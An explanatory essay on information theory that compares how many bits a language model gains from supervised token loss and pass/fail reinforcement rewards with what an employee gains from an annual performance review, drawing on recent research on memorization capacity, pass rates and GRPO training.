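# Information per update in supervised loss, episodic reinforcement reward and human performance reviews

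## What is being compared, and in what units?

Feedback changes how a learner behaves, and some kinds carry far more information than others. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) founded information theory, the mathematical study of how much a receiver can learn from a message, and brought its unit, the bit, into use. Since 2025, several researchers have applied that unit to the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models in two main ways. In supervised learning, the model predicts text and a training program corrects each prediction; in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores. The bit can also measure the information in an office performance review, so it can be used to compare machine training with the management of people, at least roughly.

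### Three learners

In an example from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a model early in its training must predict what follows "The sky is". It gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and it gives "blue" only 0.001%. The next word in the text is "blue". The training program computes a penalty, the supervised loss, which grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make "blue" more likely in that place. In practice, the program combines the corrections from many tokens, one per token, into a single adjustment, or update.

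Later the same model is asked to find out why a billing program charges some customers twice. It reads forty files, then finds and repairs the faulty function, but it also breaks a second function by making an unnecessary change. After an hour and some hundreds of thousands of tokens, it submits its work, which fails the automatic tests. The whole attempt is one episode, and the single score at the end is an outcome reward. Policy gradient, the usual training method, then makes the choices in that episode less likely, including the correct repair. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave unit tests, which either pass or fail, as his example of a reward that a machine can verify. In the same remarks, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, he credited such rewards with much of the progress of agents that can restructure a code base in an hour.

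An employee in an insurance office learns from her manager in December that her rating for the year is 3 out of 5, and he adds a few sentences of comment. During the year she settled hundreds of claims, trained a new colleague, and missed a deadline in March that the manager may not remember. The review is her update, and she will get the next one in a year.

This comparison bears on a common claim that training shapes a model far more precisely than schools, employers or governments can shape people. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose calling the means of bringing up children "crude and error-prone tools". One reason to doubt the claim is that a reward of "tests failed" after an hour's work looks much more like a performance review's "3 out of 5" than like a corrected token.

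### Surprisal and entropy

Shannon measured information by counting possibilities and taking the logarithm. A switch with two positions can store one bit. Ten switches have 2<sup>10</sup> possible states between them and store ten bits, so the logarithm makes information add up the way one expects it to. (He credited the word "bit", short for binary digit, to the statistician J. W. Tukey.)

When the possibilities are not equally likely, the information in an outcome depends on its probability *p*. The surprisal of the outcome is

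surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. A four on a fair die has probability 1/6 and a surprisal of about 2.58 bits. An outcome that was certain has a surprisal of zero. In English text, the letter z has a surprisal of 10.4 bits and the space between words has 2.4, according to lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

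Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

The average is 1 bit for the fair coin and 2.58 bits for the die, since the outcomes of each are equally surprising. For single English letters it is 4.1 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten averages only 0.47 bits, less than half as much as a fair coin, because tails gives 3.32 bits but is rare, and heads gives only 0.15. A source that nearly always produces the same outcome therefore gives little information per observation on average, even if its rare outcomes are very surprising.

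### Information about something

Entropy belongs to one uncertain quantity. Feedback involves two, the message and the thing the learner needs to know, and mutual information measures how much, on average, the one reveals about the other:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

In words, it is the uncertainty about *X* before seeing *Y* minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose someone rolls a die behind a screen and reports only whether the result is even or odd. The report reduces six possibilities to three and the uncertainty from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so it carries 1 bit about the die. If the person instead reports only whether the roll was a six, a "yes" identifies the roll and carries the full 2.58 bits, but it comes only one time in six. A "no" carries 0.26 bits, so this report carries 0.65 bits on average.

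When a model usually fails its tests, most of its feedback is like being told that a die roll was "not a six". Patel repeats his "The sky is" example with only this kind of feedback. The model tries "halcyon", then "serendipity", both of which are wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens.

Errors remove more information than one might guess. If the person behind the screen misreports odd and even one time in ten, the report is still right 90% of the time, but its mutual information with the roll falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The manager's five-point ratings also contain errors, because part of any rating comes from the rater and from luck. The shaping signal is the part of the feedback that carries information about how the learner should behave. The rest is noise, which still takes up room in the message.

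Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. It can't be calculated until *X* is defined. For a supervised token, *X* is some regularity in the text. For an outcome reward, a natural choice is the rule that decides which behaviour scores. For a performance review, *X* might be how well the employee actually worked or what her manager likes, and these two choices can give quite different amounts of information for the same rating.

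### Processing adds nothing

One theorem does much of the work in arguments about training. Suppose *X* influences *Y*, and someone computes *Z* from *Y* without any other access to *X*. The data-processing inequality then states that

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Xie's lecture notes on information theory summarize the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Someone who knows only that a hidden die roll was even could write forty pages of analysis, and they would still contain only one bit of information about the roll. If the writer also knows that the die is loaded, the analysis can contain more than one bit, but that knowledge came from another source and needs to be counted separately.

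The theorem answers a common objection about outcome rewards. After the failed billing job, the training program computes an adjustment for every trainable parameter, possibly billions of numbers, which seems like far more than one bit. Hernandez's *sft v rl* (2025) compares this list of adjustments to a long, complicated lever and the reward to a small force on its end. The model's own attempt fixed the lever's shape, which determines which weights move, before the verdict arrived. Only the verdict gave information about whether the attempt was any good. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the argument formally for policy gradient methods and restricts it to them. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it would observe along the way could learn more from the same episode.

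### Delivered, extracted, stored

A count of the bits in a signal gives the most it can deliver. Shannon used the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, which can transmit five bits per symbol, but whether it does depends on what people feed into it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord likewise cautions that his figures are the most a model could learn, because the signal may carry less than the maximum and the model may learn poorly from what it receives. Thinking Machines point out that a model that fails every attempt receives no information from its rewards, because a reward that never varies has zero entropy.

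The information a learner *extracts* is the part that changes its behaviour in the right direction. An employee convinced that her manager plays favourites may extract nothing from a rating of 3, even if it was accurate. A model can likewise lose a good correction among the noisy ones in the same update.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to measure how much a model has learned by the number of parameters that change. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model and attached an adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters, which in this case had 13. They then ran reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems, going through the set three times with four attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, within about five percentage points of what training all the model's parameters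 achieves.

Three passes with four attempts each produce 90,000 verdicts, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The thirteen trained numbers, at 16 bits each, can store 208 bits, so everything the model retained from this training fits in 208 bits. The same verdicts could equally have been used to train 7.6 billion numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reduces the method to as few as one trained number, because its mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems depend on a very short description of what training changed.

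There is a separate limit on how much a network can store. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that neural networks can hold about two bits per parameter after long training. Nobody has a comparable figure for what changes in an employee after a review.

### Per update, per hour, per career

Even once the number of bits is known, the comparison depends on what they are divided by. For a model, Patel uses bits per unit of computation, which equals samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Both factors can be low for an episode, because it takes a long time to produce and ends in a reward the model may well have expected.

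The comparison per update depends on how many verdicts each update uses. A pass/fail verdict distinguishes two cases and a five-point rating distinguishes five, so one rating can easily carry more information than one verdict. But one update to a model draws on many episodes. According to figures from Thinking Machines, each update in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, pooled 512 attempts, and 512 verdicts can carry far more information than a single rating.

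The comparison changes again if we divide the information by the amount of behaviour the feedback covers. Each supervised token gets its own correction, while the verdict on the billing job covers an hour of work and the December rating covers a year. As developers move to longer tasks, the model's feedback becomes more like the employee's on this measure. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, imagines training models on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..."

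Over a whole run or career, the gap reverses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million episodes, while someone with an annual review and a forty-year career gets forty ratings. The right denominator depends on the question, since estimating how precisely a single correction can steer a learner requires a different figure from estimating how far years of correction can take it.

### What a bit count leaves out

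Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information, because a telegraph has to carry whatever message the customer chooses. Warren Weaver points out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can therefore contain the same amount of information. By this measure, a page of random digits contains more information than a page of a surgical manual.

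Ord observes that a reward for success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas supervised training also corrects the model on details of little use to anybody, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) goes further and treats most of the bits in supervised training as noise *from the point of view of the task*. Morris and colleagues suggest that this happens because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so a model that learns to imitate it must absorb the phrasing along with the mathematics. When a model makes several attempts and each gets a score, the features that matter correlate with the score and the others average out.

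That argument relies heavily on the reward. The 2026 essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If the tests for the billing program miss the double charge, "tests passed" still provides up to one bit of information, but only about how the program did on the tests.

A count of the feedback also omits what the learner picks up elsewhere. Patel's example is an entrepreneur on her second company. She knows far more than she did before her first, and hardly any of what she learned in between came from whether the first one succeeded or failed. The employee in the insurance office has also had a year of phone calls, irritated customers and colleagues' advice before her manager gives her the number.

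## How much information does a supervised token carry?

The supervised loss is already a measure of information. At each position in a text, the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and computes

loss = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

This is the token's surprisal, with the model's own expectations supplying the probability. A correct token to which the model gave probability *p* therefore carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Researchers call the average of this quantity over a text the cross-entropy. (Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which only changes the unit: one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

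In Patel's example, the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, after "The sky is", so "blue" carries 16.6 bits for that model. Each doubling of the probability removes one bit, so "blue" carries 6.6 bits once the model gives it 1%, 1 bit at 50%, and only 0.15 at 90%. If the next text instead reads "The sky is falling" and the model gives "falling" 2%, that token carries 5.6 bits, even if exactly 2% of such sentences end that way and the model has nothing left to learn about them.

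*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss is also the length of a message. Two people with identical copies of a model can compress text by agreeing on a code that gives short codewords to the tokens the model expects. Sending "blue" then takes about 17 bits early in training and about 1 bit later, when the model predicts it better.

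### Sixteen, eleven and three bits

Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the most a model can learn from one token at three stages of training. For an untrained model, the limit is about 16 bits, enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 (GPT-3) or 100,000 (GPT-4). Once the model has learned how often each token occurs, the limit falls to about 11 bits on average. It falls much further as the model learns to use the preceding words to predict the next token. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model predicts trillions of tokens of text. Three bits is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

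The last figure, 3 bits per token, is the model's remaining loss, not the amount it learns from each token. A good part of that loss comes from text that nobody could predict.

### Bob's favorite color

Patel gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". Suppose that such texts end in red, blue, green or black equally often, and that nothing earlier in them shows which Bob this is. A perfect model gives each color 25%, and its loss is 2 bits every time, however long it trains. A less experienced model that spreads its guesses evenly over sixteen colors has a loss of 4 bits. It can get rid of 2 of them by learning which four colors occur. Those 2 bits are reducible loss, and the other 2 are irreducible. In general,

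average loss = *H*(text) + *D*(text‖model),

where *H* is the entropy of the next token given everything before it, and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities being wrong. Only *D* is reducible.

The mutual information between the token and the regularity comes to the same amount, 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

The irreducible part still moves the parameters. The training program makes "red" more likely after one text and "green" more likely after the next, and these adjustments cancel out only on average. Patel argues that late in pretraining this noise drowns out the signal from the few tokens the model could still learn from. He suspects, but is not sure, that this is related to why developers use more tokens in each update as pretraining goes on.

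*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the loss is structure that a model can learn, using models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images. Learnable structure made up a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Web text had the most learnable structure, while over 99% of the information in the images was random, mainly the exact values of pixels.

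Whether a token is random depends on the model predicting it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of pseudorandom number generators, whose output is completely predictable from the starting number but looks like pure noise without it. Bob's color also becomes predictable if the model can see that he ordered green paint ten pages earlier. A larger model, or one that can take in more text at once, can therefore learn from tokens that were noise to a smaller one. For any given model, though, the shaping signal in a token can't exceed the reducible part, which may be a small share of the 3 bits late in pretraining.

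### Adding up what the model absorbs

Nobody can measure the reducible loss of a single token directly, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Over a whole training run there is a way round this, called prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential"). Developers record the loss on each token just before the model trains on it. After training they measure the final loss, and then they add up the differences:

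information absorbed ≈ Σ (loss at that moment − final loss).

On a chart of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final level.

The reasoning comes from a message-sending problem. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, while Bob has the questions, the same untrained model and the same training program. Alice encodes the first answer using the model and sends it to Bob. They both train their copies on that answer, and Alice encodes the second answer using the updated model. They repeat this for the remaining answers, and by the end Bob has all the answers and the trained model, although Alice never sent him any parameters. If Bob had started with the trained model, the answers would have taken fewer bits to send. Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) interprets the difference as the information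 that the trained parameters contain about the data, and *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) builds a general measure on this idea.

Supervised labels can carry surprisingly little information. Blier and Ollivier studied the 60,000 training labels in a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each label is one of ten digits, so sending them all outright would take about 199,000 bits. Encoding them with a network that learned from the labels along the way took 4,100 bits, and the network ended up classifying 99.5% of new digits correctly. By this measure, it can't have absorbed more than 4,100 bits from the labels, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

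Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 example answers of 500 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens. The loss starts at 0.9 bits per token, falls steadily to 0.6 over the first two-thirds of the answers, and stays there. The average loss during training is 0.7 bits per token, so Alice would need 350,000 bits to send the answers. With the finished model she would need 300,000. The difference is 50,000 bits, or 0.1 bit per token and 50 bits per answer. The first answer supplies nearly 150 bits and the last few hundred supply none. Adding up the surprisals would give a total seven times as large.

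The result depends on where one measures the final loss. Donoway and colleagues measure it on new examples. If a network memorizes 1,000 random digits as labels, it still can't predict the next one, so its loss on new examples stays at 3.3 bits per digit and their measure gives zero. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead subtract the final loss on the training examples, which is zero for this network, and get about 3,300 bits. Their measure includes what the network memorized as well as what carries over to new text. They proved that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, their measure is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. The proof doesn't cover language models in pretraining, which never come close to fitting their text perfectly.

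Finzi and colleagues treat the calculation as a crude estimate because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be a bound on anything. The prequential figure was typically several times larger than the one from their slower, more rigorous method. The 50,000 bits in the fine-tuning case may therefore be several times too high, but are unlikely to be much too low.

The same area shows how the yield per token declines. Researchers have found that the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, roughly follows

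loss = *E* + (*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup> + (*D*/*D*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>,

where *E* is the irreducible part and the other constants depend on the kind of data. If the model is large enough for the middle term to vanish, the area above the final loss works out at

β/(1−β) · *D*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> · *D*<sup>1−β</sup>.

If β = 0.3, for example, ten times as much text gives only five times as much absorbed information, so the average token in the larger collection contributes half as much.

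A few bits can change much of a model's behavior. Donoway and colleagues mention that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, among them "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If the model gives these three equal probability, one example that ends in "4" supplies 1.6 bits. The model could already add, but that example may change how it answers every arithmetic question from then on. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure to separate fine-tuning that teaches a model something new from fine-tuning that brings out what it had already learned.

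### How much fits in the parameters

Whatever a model retains from training has to fit in its parameters, and researchers have measured how much they hold. In an early experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits the facts contained. They trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these facts, then used the models' accuracy to work out how many bits they had stored. Across a wide range of sizes and designs, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

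In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences with no grammar, each made of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Since no sequence helps to predict another, a model can lower its loss only by memorizing. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

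The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the setting. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test with progressively longer training and got 3.95 bits per parameter for a whole model and 2 to 3.4 for adapters. At equal size, adapters attached to a model's attention layers (which combine information from different positions in the text) stored a third less than adapters on the layers that process each position separately. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the working range for language models, which seems reasonable for text. All of these figures reflect what ordinary training stored, so the true capacity could be higher.

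These measurements change the result of a check Ord made on his figure of 3 bits per token. He assumed that GPT-4 had about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, at roughly 30 bits each, and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text, which gave a capacity of 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, and he guessed that losses in learning and losses in storage had balanced out. At 2 to 4 usable bits per parameter, the same model can store only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token.

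Smaller models have even less capacity per training token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it holds about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Even the entire model file, around 32 gigabytes, comes to less than 0.02 bits per token. The model may have absorbed more during training and overwritten some of it, but it can't have kept anywhere near 3 bits per token. Ord's comparison with reinforcement learning starts from the 3-bit figure, so it compares upper limits rather than amounts learned, as he himself warns.

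In the fine-tuning case, by contrast, even a small adapter has ample capacity. Storing 50,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter takes 25,000 parameters, and the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues attached to a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had about 406,000.

### Which tokens mattered?

Suppose a developer trains a model on a programmer's correct repair for the billing program that charges some customers twice. The repair introduces a variable with an odd name and changes one "less than or equal to" sign to "less than". Only the changed sign stops the double charge. The model had given that sign a probability of 50%, so it carries 1 bit, while the variable's name carries 10. The loss on the name, which could have been anything, is therefore ten times the loss on the sign.

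Nothing in the demonstration corrects this, because the loss gives every token equal weight. Morris and colleagues raised this difficulty with worked solutions in their paper on 13 parameters.

Tan and colleagues tested how much incidental material a model picks up in this way. They fine-tuned a small model to read personnel records and answer questions such as "What is the ID of user00914?", whose answers were in the records. Among the training examples they planted secrets, such as a two-digit code for some other user, that appeared only in the answer to be imitated. The model learned to read the records perfectly, and it also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. For eight-digit numbers, it stored about a sixth of the information when a number appeared once in the training set and nine-tenths when it appeared 16 times. Storing the secrets was not a mistake, since each was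 the correct answer to its own question, but the training program had no way to tell whether a code was needed or should be kept private.

Developers can supply some of the missing information. They often compute the loss only on the answer, so that the model doesn't train on the wording of the question. Labeling the source of a text also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk text, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact than they did without the junk. When the useful texts began with a marker, much like the name of a trusted website, the reduction was only twofold.

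Several demonstrations of the same task also help. Ten programmers fixing the same bug will choose different names for the variable but all change the same sign, so the sign is easier to predict than the names, and the model learns it more reliably. Extra demonstrations only help the model ignore details that vary. If all ten programmers also open with a friendly sentence, the greeting is as consistent as the fix, and the model learns both.

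## How much information does an outcome reward carry?

An outcome reward doesn't depend on a friendly greeting or an odd variable name. If the model's repair of the billing program passes the tests, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For a model that passes with probability *p*, its pass rate on the task, the verdict has the same entropy as a bent coin that lands heads with probability *p*:

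*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1−*p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1−*p*).

On average, a learner can get no more information from a pass/fail reward than the entropy of the verdict, because only the verdict adds anything new about which attempts pass. Often the learner gets less. A program that breaks off in the middle of a line is bound to fail, so its reward of 0 adds no information. Faulty tests also reduce the information. If the pass rate is 1% and the tests give the wrong verdict 1% of the time, about half of all passes are false, and the average falls from 0.081 bits to 0.060.

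A verdict carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time, because the slope of *H*(*p*), log<sub>2</sub>((1−*p*)/*p*), is zero only at *p* = 1/2. The table compares *H*(*p*) with the surprisal of the correct answer, which is the information the model would get from being told the answer.

| Pass rate | Pass/fail verdict, *H*(*p*) | Correct answer, −log<sub>2</sub> *p* |
|---|---|---|
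| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |

### Patel's pass-rate argument

Patel compares these two quantities for answers that are one token long. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of 0.001%. Showing it the correct token provides 16.6 bits of information, while telling it whether its own guess was right provides less than 0.0002 bits. The model would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of guessing right at least once.

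On average, the correct answer carries at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The comparison seems to reverse at pass rates above 50% because, as readers of Patel's essay pointed out, it sets a single case against an average. At a pass rate of 90%, the correct answer has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while the verdict has an entropy of 0.47. The 0.15 bits applies when the likely answer turns out to be correct, whereas the 0.47 includes the rare surprises. If a model gives three possible answers accurate probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning the correct answer brings 1.49 bits on average, and a verdict on an answer sampled with those probabilities brings 0.91. With only two possible answers, the two amounts are equal, since "wrong" identifies the other answer.

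Patel then considers how much of a training run takes place at each pass rate. He assumes, by analogy with the scaling laws for loss, that every tenfold increase in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to near certainty takes five such increases, and the information in a verdict reaches half a bit only during the last one.

Several readers doubted this assumption because scaling laws describe loss or error rates, not pass rates. One suggested that getting from 0 to 90% takes about as much computation as getting from 90% to 99%. The model would then spend much more of its training at high pass rates, but verdicts become predictable there too, carrying only 0.08 bits at 99%, the same as at 1%. Toby Ord notes in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that this could be a problem for uses that need reliability above 99%.

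Patel's main point holds without the assumption about computation. A model that almost never succeeds at a task learns almost nothing from being told whether each attempt succeeded, so something else has to raise its pass rate first. Patel mentions pretraining, more thinking time for each attempt, and a curriculum that gets harder as the model improves. He also explains the success of self-play in games this way, since an opponent of about equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the argument and applies it to mid-training, a stage of supervised training on text that resembles the behavior developers want. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent at work, so without this stage a model would rarely succeed at agentic tasks.

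In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving pass rates towards 50% speeds up training. They gave a model eight attempts at each task. If only one or two passed, the researchers started new attempts partway through a successful one. If six or seven passed, they started new attempts partway through a failed one, so the model had to recover from its own mistakes. They adjusted the length of the replayed part to keep the new pass rates near 50%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the best coding score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter one did so in 173 hours instead of 268.

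Some of the time saved came from not generating the replayed steps. A smaller run on mathematics gives better evidence for the entropy argument. A version with replayed parts of fixed length had more usable tasks per update than the adjustable version (85 against 80), but its pass rates were further from 50%. It took 131 updates to converge, while the adjustable version took 110. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

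### Several attempts at the same task

Developers usually have the model make several attempts at each prompt and compare the results, as Zhu and colleagues do with groups of eight. In their paper on 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues calculate that *k* attempts provide at most *k*·*H*(*R*) bits of useful information, where *H*(*R*) is the entropy of one reward. For 16 attempts, that is at most 16 bits. Hernandez derives a limit of log<sub>2</sub>(*k*+1) bits, which is only 4.1 bits for 16 attempts.

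The limits differ because Hernandez assumes there is one hidden correct answer. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and answers 12, 15, 15 and 18. The correct answer is 12, 15, 18 or none of these. Only four patterns of reward are possible, so the four rewards together carry at most 2 bits. The second 15 adds no information because it must get the same reward as the first.

Four different repairs to the billing program, on the other hand, could pass or fail in any combination, which gives 16 possible patterns and up to 4 bits of information. Morris and colleagues' limit allows for this because it treats the reward for each response as a separate unknown.

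When a problem has a single answer, both limits apply, and the smaller one sets the maximum. At a pass rate of 50%, 16 attempts provide at most 4.1 bits, which is Hernandez's limit. At 1%, the limit from Morris and colleagues is lower, at 1.3 bits. If 1,000 answers are equally likely and the model tries 16 different ones, the rewards carry 0.18 bits on average.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

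A training program can also fail to use information that the rewards carry. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of policy gradient, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 passes, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26.

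If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The gradient, the list of adjustments that the program computes for the parameters, is then zero as well. The same happens if all 16 pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards,

σ = √(*k*(*G*−*k*))/*G*,

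where *k* of the *G* attempts pass. This is largest for an even split.

The chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1−*p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With a 1% pass rate and 16 attempts, this is 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or 85%. About 14% of groups contain exactly one success, and about 1% contain more. Most groups therefore don't change the model, while a few change it a lot, which is why Patel describes training at low pass rates as extremely noisy. Sixteen failures in a row carry 0.23 bits of information at this pass rate, but GRPO does not use it.

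*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold pass rate below which most groups produce no gradient. The threshold is about 4% for groups of 16 and 8% for groups of 8. At the worst point in the training the paper describes, 85% of groups produced no gradient, and the model practically stopped changing.

Such groups are common even in training that works. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that over 35% of problems gave no gradient when they trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A developer who discards 35% of the problems and samples replacements has to sample about 1.5 times as many problems for each update. Zhu and colleagues found that 51% of the groups in their mathematics run were all passes or all failures, although they had already removed problems that a model solved at least three-quarters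 of the time. In their coding runs, each update started with 64 tasks, of which on average only 26 had mixed results for the smaller model and 31 for the larger.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the waste with a program that tries two more attempts at a time when the first eight at a problem all fail, stopping when one succeeds or the budget runs out. The program also changes the baseline by adding one pass and one fail to the counts when it estimates each pass rate, so zero passes out of eight counts as 10%. The failures then score slightly below the baseline and have some effect on the model. Together with a rule for discarding surplus failures, these changes cut training computation by about 48% without lowering accuracy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that when a model with hundreds of billions of parameters was trained with several such measures, about 5% of groups still had identical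 rewards.

### How many bits in a training run?

Thinking Machines estimated how much information the rewards supplied in two training runs by counting one bit per attempt. Their own run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes.

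One bit per attempt is a high estimate, because it requires a pass rate of 50% throughout. If the pass rate in the MATH run had been 10%, the limit would have been about 150,000 bits. Hernandez's limit also applies, since a competition problem usually has one correct answer. At 5 bits per group of 32 attempts, that limit is about 50,000 bits for the whole run.

Ord divides the information by the number of tokens the model writes. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and the version from May 2025 used about 23,000. In both cases, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, Ord uses a figure from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded about half the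 time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

Ord compares these rates with 3 bits per token in pretraining. The gap is much smaller when the rates are compared with what models can retain. The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens can hold about 0.002 bits per token of its pretraining text. That is 20 times Ord's limit for an attempt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 times his limit for an attempt of a million.

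Information per token falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, METR found that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every seven months. If the number of tokens grows in proportion and the reward is still a single verdict, the information per token halves every seven months. It can also fall within one training run. In an exchange with a critic, Ord noted that the average response in DeepSeek's training grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. When responses lengthen at a steady rate, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundred times as much computation produces only ten times as many verdicts.

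### The dispute over "one bit per episode"

Thinking Machines wrote in an article that reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per episode, while supervised learning provides a number proportional to the number of tokens. The comparison started an argument among researchers on social media in 2025.

Rishabh Agarwal objected that a reward confirming a solution found once in a million attempts should change the model more than one confirming a solution found once in ten. He is right about the successes themselves. The first reward carries 19.9 bits and the second 3.3, both far more than one bit. But the one-bit limit is an average over all attempts, including failures. A million attempts at the harder task deliver about 21 bits in total, nearly all of them from the one success.

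On the related question of how strongly training should respond to rare successes, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard reinforcement learning responds less strongly than it should, which bears on Agarwal's objection. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, so raising one task from 0.1% to 1.1% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. Supervised learning maximizes the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, which multiplies each task's gradient by 1/*p*, where *p* is the task's pass rate. The same small improvement then counts 500 times as much at a pass rate of 0.1% as at 50%.

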